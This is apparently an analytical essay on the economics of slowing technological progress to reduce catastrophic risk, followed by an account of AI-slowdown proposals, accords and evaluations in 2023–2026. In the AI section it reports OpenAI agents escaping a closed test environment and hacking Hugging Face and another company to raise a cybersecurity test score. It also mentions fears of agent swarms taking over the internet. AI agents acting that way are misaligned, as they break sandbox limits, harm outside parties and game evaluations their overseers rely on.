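Acceleration can also raise the risk if safety improves at a pace that technology can't speed up. Laws, treaties and institutions, for example, may take decades to develop however fast engineers work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time, so the danger rises with technology and falls only as time passes. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about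 14 per cent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

The same thing can happen in the simpler example. Suppose protection will be ready in fifty years whatever engineers do, and a slowdown postpones the dangerous technology by 25 years. People face an annual risk of 0.2 per cent for the first 25 years and 0.6 per cent for the next 25, and their chance of survival rises from 74 to 82 per cent. If the danger is state risk, the result would be the same if protection depended on technology but people made up all the lost ground after the delay. A pause can therefore be safer than steady progress if people recover quickly, but not if it permanently postpones protection.

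The effect of speed on transition risk depends on whether several dangerous steps are riskier together than one at a time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the cumulative risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and halves its duration, so the cumulative risk doubles. In the example, the chance of survival would fall from 74 to 55 per cent.

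Real progress probably involves both kinds of danger. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the 2025 paper's conclusion that the safest growth rate may then be finite but remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". If half the danger in the example is state risk and half is transition risk with a ζ of 2, the present speed is already the safest. Going twice as fast or half as fast would reduce the chance of survival to about 69 per cent. Stopping would be best for a long time because it avoids the dangerous steps, but the remaining state risk would eventually make catastrophe certain.

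With good policy, acceleration can reduce even transition risk, because a planner who sees more danger spends more on preventing it. Once the planner has begun to act, acceleration reduces risk whenever ζ is below 5, given the values in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it treats all safety measures like wastewater monitoring for new diseases, which covers every laboratory at once. Each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, for example.

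### Doubts about the planner

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can care little about the distant future, but the model assumes that a single planner chooses for everybody. Such a planner would own no nuclear weapons because there would be nobody to deter, yet nine countries have them. Countries that fear each other may keep building dangerous things however rich they become, and in models of races each competitor bears only part of the harm it risks causing.

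Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy is not optimal. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They answer that a slowdown lowers state risk only if the failure of policy is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. This is a fair way to frame the question, but we cannot answer it with their model.

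Rich countries have a mixed record on smaller dangers. They led the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals and paid poorer countries to join, much as the model would predict. Germany could also afford safety, but it closed its nuclear reactors before its coal plants, which are more dangerous. Greater willingness to pay for safety helps only if governments spend the money on the right dangers.

According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection to the 2020 version of the paper, in which danger comes from how much people produce and consume. Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks probably come from the growth of technology itself. If so, the paper gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a post on possible extensions of the model, gives the partial answer that ideas in academic papers do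 no direct damage until somebody uses them. That seems right for nuclear weapons, which require large factories, but less so for a pathogen that a small group could make from published instructions.

The 2024 draft makes danger depend on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers Thorstad's criticism. But their answer assumes that society can always spend money to reduce the danger without becoming poorer. That assumption fails if technology lowers the cost of destruction faster than the cost of protection. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in 2020 that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable under some conditions.

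Some commentators have drawn much stronger conclusions from this work. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, tells policymakers that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner.

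### Slowing some technologies and speeding others

Their main results also apply only when all technology speeds up or slows down together. Governments and funders can often be more selective. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Bostrom and others call this approach differential technological development.

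If one technology accounts for a third of the danger in the example, or 0.2 of the 0.6 per cent a year, postponing it until protection is ready raises survival from 74 to 82 per cent, provided everything else continues at the same speed. Income keeps growing, though without whatever that technology would have added. Even a short delay may be worthwhile. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential development "could be quite valuable" if AI is about to transform the world.

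A selective slowdown is also easier to sustain than a general one, because each country gives up much less. But it must still last despite competition over the technology being slowed, which may be the one that offers the greatest military advantage.

It is also hard to tell dangerous technologies from protective ones, as is already the case in research on germs and mirror-image molecules. Regulators may confuse the two, and strict rules can delay the protective ones. These difficulties are good reasons to choose narrow targets for restriction, but they do not make a general slowdown more attractive, since it would delay vaccines too.

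### How much delay is worth accepting

People who agree about the risks may still disagree about how long to wait. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers how a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, should view delay. Settling the nearby galaxies could support enormous numbers of people. On a conservative estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed.

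Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. For anyone who accepts this, a 39 per cent loss of income hardly matters compared with whether a slowdown reduces the risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute.

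The conclusion depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who are alive or will come to exist anyway. Such views can favour slowing down, although they are often thought to favour speed. In the example, the chance of catastrophe within 40 years is about 8 per cent if progress stops and 21 per cent if it continues. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write, "Concern for the short term can motivate slowing tech."

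The answer changes if progress could greatly improve or lengthen the lives of people alive today. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied this trade-off, first for technology in general in 2016 and then for AI. In the model in Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on γ. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk, stopping it ends both the growth and the danger, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Society should continue as long as another year's growth is worth more than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything:

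| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Best time to stop | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before (γ = 1) | After 40 years | 33% |
| Half the one before (γ = 2) | After 4.5 years | 4% |

People who already live comfortably should therefore risk little for more consumption. They should accept much more risk if AI would also cut death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden's extension of the model, adds the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the original calculations. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

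In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and focuses on longer life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept death rates at those of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

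That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. If people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, even 1,360 extra years justify a risk of only about 44 per cent. Bostrom's fuller models also account for better quality of life, people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and progress in safety. In these models, it is often best to move quickly until the technology is available, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the actual system to study. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want the technology soon than those who are young and comfortable.

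The two moral views can recommend very different delays even when they agree on every fact. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to act is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate. For humanity's survival, the background hazard is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, say 0.2 per cent. For an individual with 40 years to live, it is the yearly chance of dying of anything, about 2.5 per cent. If the risk of the transition shrinks by 5 per cent of its current size each year, the best delays are:

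| Initial risk of the transition | To maximise humanity's chance of survival | To maximise the life expectancy of people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 years | None |
| 50% | 51 years | 9 years |

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic, in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects people to quote its calculation as advice, even though it omits almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not necessarily the one to endorse overall, but may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. The paper's calculations also assume that humanity makes the decision together. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles than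 humanity as a whole, so better safety techniques might encourage some of them to go ahead sooner.

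## Artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026 the heads of rival AI companies said the technology was advancing too fast and they wanted to slow it down. By early December no law or treaty limited how fast it could advance. It is not clear that a slowdown in AI has begun, so nobody can yet say whether one would last.

In an earlier appeal, an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the thousands who signed. The institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. No leading laboratory paused, no government stepped in, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. A laboratory that stopped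 would have had no way to check that its rivals had stopped too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

### The calls for a slower pace

Worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human help, revived the idea of a slowdown. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. Anthropic was also the first leading laboratory to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment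 and hacked at least two other companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

The same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone under such intense competition. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the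 brakes and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to the car.

Amodei went further in his essay, which he published on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

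1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

For the third step, Amodei described several levels of agreement, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. An even harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side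 keep its deterrent. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because the superpowers responded to the cap on launchers by putting more warheads on each missile.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company did not have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption to deal with safety.

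### How Washington and Beijing responded

President Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 29 September he nevertheless hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed a one-page accord promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

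China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering", and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China also called it a "Cold War tactic". But during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later in September, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and in November they reached an understanding on military AI. A hotline could help stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and rules for military AI would restrain one use of the technology, but neither country has accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI.

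### Promises and actions

| Proposal | What people said or promised | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed it | Anthropic says it has taken first voluntary steps; no binding limit exists |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them | A team began work at Anthropic in October |
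| Audits and board oversight | Six companies promised them at the White House | Companies comply voluntarily |
| Cooperation between the United States and China | The two governments took steps towards an incident hotline | Neither has accepted a speed limit |

The most concrete result is the access given to independent evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

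METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because such details "could accelerate other AI developers". Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between transparency and security in arms control. Evaluators can ease the conflict by seeing the evidence and publishing only a conclusion. Rivals then have to trust the evaluators, which is better than having to trust the company.

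Other restraints in 2026 limited who could use a model but did not stop companies from building better ones. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from release because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Goldstein describes both episodes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company can keep a model from the public and still use it to develop the next one, so measures like these may not slow the development of the most advanced models at all.

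### Whether the pace has changed

Nothing so far suggests the companies have slowed down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra in September to GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Release dates are weak evidence, though, because a company could slow its research and still sell improvements it had already made.

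Better evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

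*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, reports tests of public models. The tests measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows roughly tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers evaluators can check.

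These tests came only ten weeks after Amodei's essay, too early to show the effect of any promise made in September. In that time, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 55 per cent, and one that grows at half that speed gains about 24 per cent. That difference is hard to detect with an imprecise measurement, and companies had probably trained many of the models before September. A test in mid-2027 will provide much better evidence.

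Progress has also been uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on this kind of judgment, self-improvement may speed up less than Amodei fears. But Mowshowitz reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Much of AI research is also coding and experiments, which the models already do very well.

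### Whether anyone can afford to slow down alone

Most of the companies' leaders say they would slow down if the others did. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, calls this a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to hold back without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, researchers, and any influence over how the winner behaves.

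Amodei gives particular weight to that influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", because rivals copy its safety practices when they see that these attract talented people. This works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". By this argument, if Anthropic lost the lead, it would lose a way to make the whole industry safer. But any laboratory that trusts itself more than its rivals can use the same reasoning.

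Katja Grace criticised such reasoning in *Time* magazine in 2023. She argued that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the AI itself may win, in which case every human competitor loses. She imagined a crowd on thin ice with great riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints, thinking that another might sprint anyway and take less care. Amodei says he does not favour rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Even so, a company that keeps pace with its rivals for the sake of safety adds to the pressure on them to hurry.

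If Grace is right about the danger, the competitors are in a stag hunt, and it helps greatly if each knows that the others would hold back. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. The September endorsements helped in the same way. But one important competitor who thinks the danger is small is enough to prevent coordination. In the payoff tables used earlier, a rival that expects 5 from racing alone will race whatever the other side does. A side that expects only 2 from racing alone should then race as well, since it gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Trump's view that people exaggerate the risks therefore matters even to those who are sure he is wrong.

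### Who benefits from a slowdown

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. A limit that slows everyone equally benefits the leader by preserving its lead. Amodei acknowledges this when he promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

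The charge is a good reason to have other people write the rules, but it does not show that a slowdown is unnecessary. Governments were right to ban CFCs even though DuPont expected to profit from the replacements. A more practical difficulty is that those who are behind will want something in return for slowing down. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet in 1922 partly because the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Amodei's plan offers China little besides greater safety, because he also wants to keep the American export controls that deny China the best chips.

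He supports the controls because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That fear also limits how far he would slow down, and in November he repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. A leader can gain some of that time alone by slowing down until its rivals catch up, but probably not all of it. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

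Goldstein thinks the American lead rests mainly on better access to computing power, which China is determined to obtain. Beijing may see a speed limit combined with export controls as a way to make a temporary disadvantage permanent. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, suggest that China's refusal partly reflects fierce opposition to American containment of its economy. Singer thinks China's position may change if its companies begin to see catastrophic risks in their own models. That is plausible, given how much the Hugging Face incident affected American executives, but relying on it would mean waiting for an alarming failure in China.

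### What a defector would gain

In a passage of its June report quoted by Goldstein, Anthropic warns that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Amodei is more hopeful in his essay, arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

This is true if both sides slow down together, but a stricter speed limit makes cheating more attractive. Suppose self-improving AI could advance ten times as fast as the limit allows. A laboratory that secretly ignored the limit for three months would make as much progress as its rivals would in 30 months. If the limit were half the unrestrained speed, the laboratory would make only as much progress as they would in six months. A mild limit is therefore easier to keep, but it gives safety researchers less extra time.

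The most important unknown is how soon such a lead would become decisive. If a few months' advantage in AI only brought higher profits, rivals could respond much as they could have responded to an extra battleship, but if it let one side take control of its rivals' computers or weapons, they might have no time to respond. Nobody has observed an advantage of that second kind, and governments must decide without knowing whether it is possible.

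### Chips, data centres and algorithms

Computing power is the easiest part of AI to monitor. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Few companies can make the chips. Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing. Goldstein thinks a pause cannot be enforced without controlling this supply chain, including physical devices to verify how companies use the chips.

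Tracking AI chips could become more useful as AI takes over research. Anthropic's report suggests that the pace of research would then depend "entirely" on the availability of computing power, since the number of human researchers would no longer limit it. But the stock of chips is growing fast. According to Goldstein, total computing capacity has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022, doubling at least every six months. Gan's scenario of a shrinking response window assumes almost exactly this rate.

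Counting chips does not show how they are used, because the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Anthropic's report describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Leicht would first want the industry to decide whether a limit should cover a model's abilities, the amount of computing power, or how a company divides that power between serving customers and developing new systems. Limiting how a company divides its computing power would need inspectors inside the company.

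Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because a researcher can discover one without building anything. If improvements cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a secret project would need only a ninth as many chips after two years. Governments would have to inspect smaller and smaller data centres, eventually including a great many ordinary ones. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Employees who report violations would help, as defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme did, but if a laboratory uses AI for most of its research, fewer people may know what it is doing.

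### How many competitors have to agree

So few companies develop frontier AI that their representatives can still meet in one room, as they did at the White House. A slowdown would need the cooperation of perhaps five or six American companies and a similar number of Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. The American and Chinese governments have legal power over nearly all of them. This is closer to the situation with CFCs, which a few chemical companies made, than to embryo editing, which many clinics could try.

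The small number of competitors helps less than it might, because one defector could undo much of the benefit. Leicht notes that part of the industry has not joined the consensus and that a single major developer outside it would leave almost as much risk. The number of competitors will also grow if the same capabilities become cheaper. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. No government can recall such a model after its release. A slowdown at the frontier would at least delay the spread of dangerous capabilities to everyone.

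### What could end a slowdown

The most immediate pressure is financial. AI companies' share prices fell after the September announcements. Martin cites a projection that AI investment will account for as much as 2.5 per cent of the American economy in 2027, so a sharp slowdown would hurt many people with no connection to the companies. Altman accepted a financial cost when he postponed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in the autumn, after warning investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its new shareholders expect growth.

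Amodei may be right that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, but slowing down has become much harder in the three years since. Cobb drew a similar lesson from genetic engineering.

American law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit their progress may break the rules against collusion. Leicht and Singer note that some people think Trump could use those rules to stop the companies. Legislation would remove this obstacle and bind even a company that doubted its rivals' promises. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier. Such a law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so an American slowdown could still collapse if one of them seemed about to take the lead.

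Nobody has said precisely when a slowdown should end, whereas the biologists' pause of 1974 had a planned review. Amodei wants time to make AI systems reliably safe, but researchers have no agreed test that would show they had succeeded. Without one, a company losing money could declare the problem solved, and its critics could keep asking for another year. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist addresses the more basic dispute over whether the prospect of self-improving AI justifies slowing down at all.

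The evaluators at Anthropic are a first step towards letting rivals see each other's progress quickly, which helps to sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But time is short if Amodei's forecasts are even roughly right. Anthropic said in its June report that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and added, "We don't have that long." In September Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time, and by early December it had passed no law to limit the pace.
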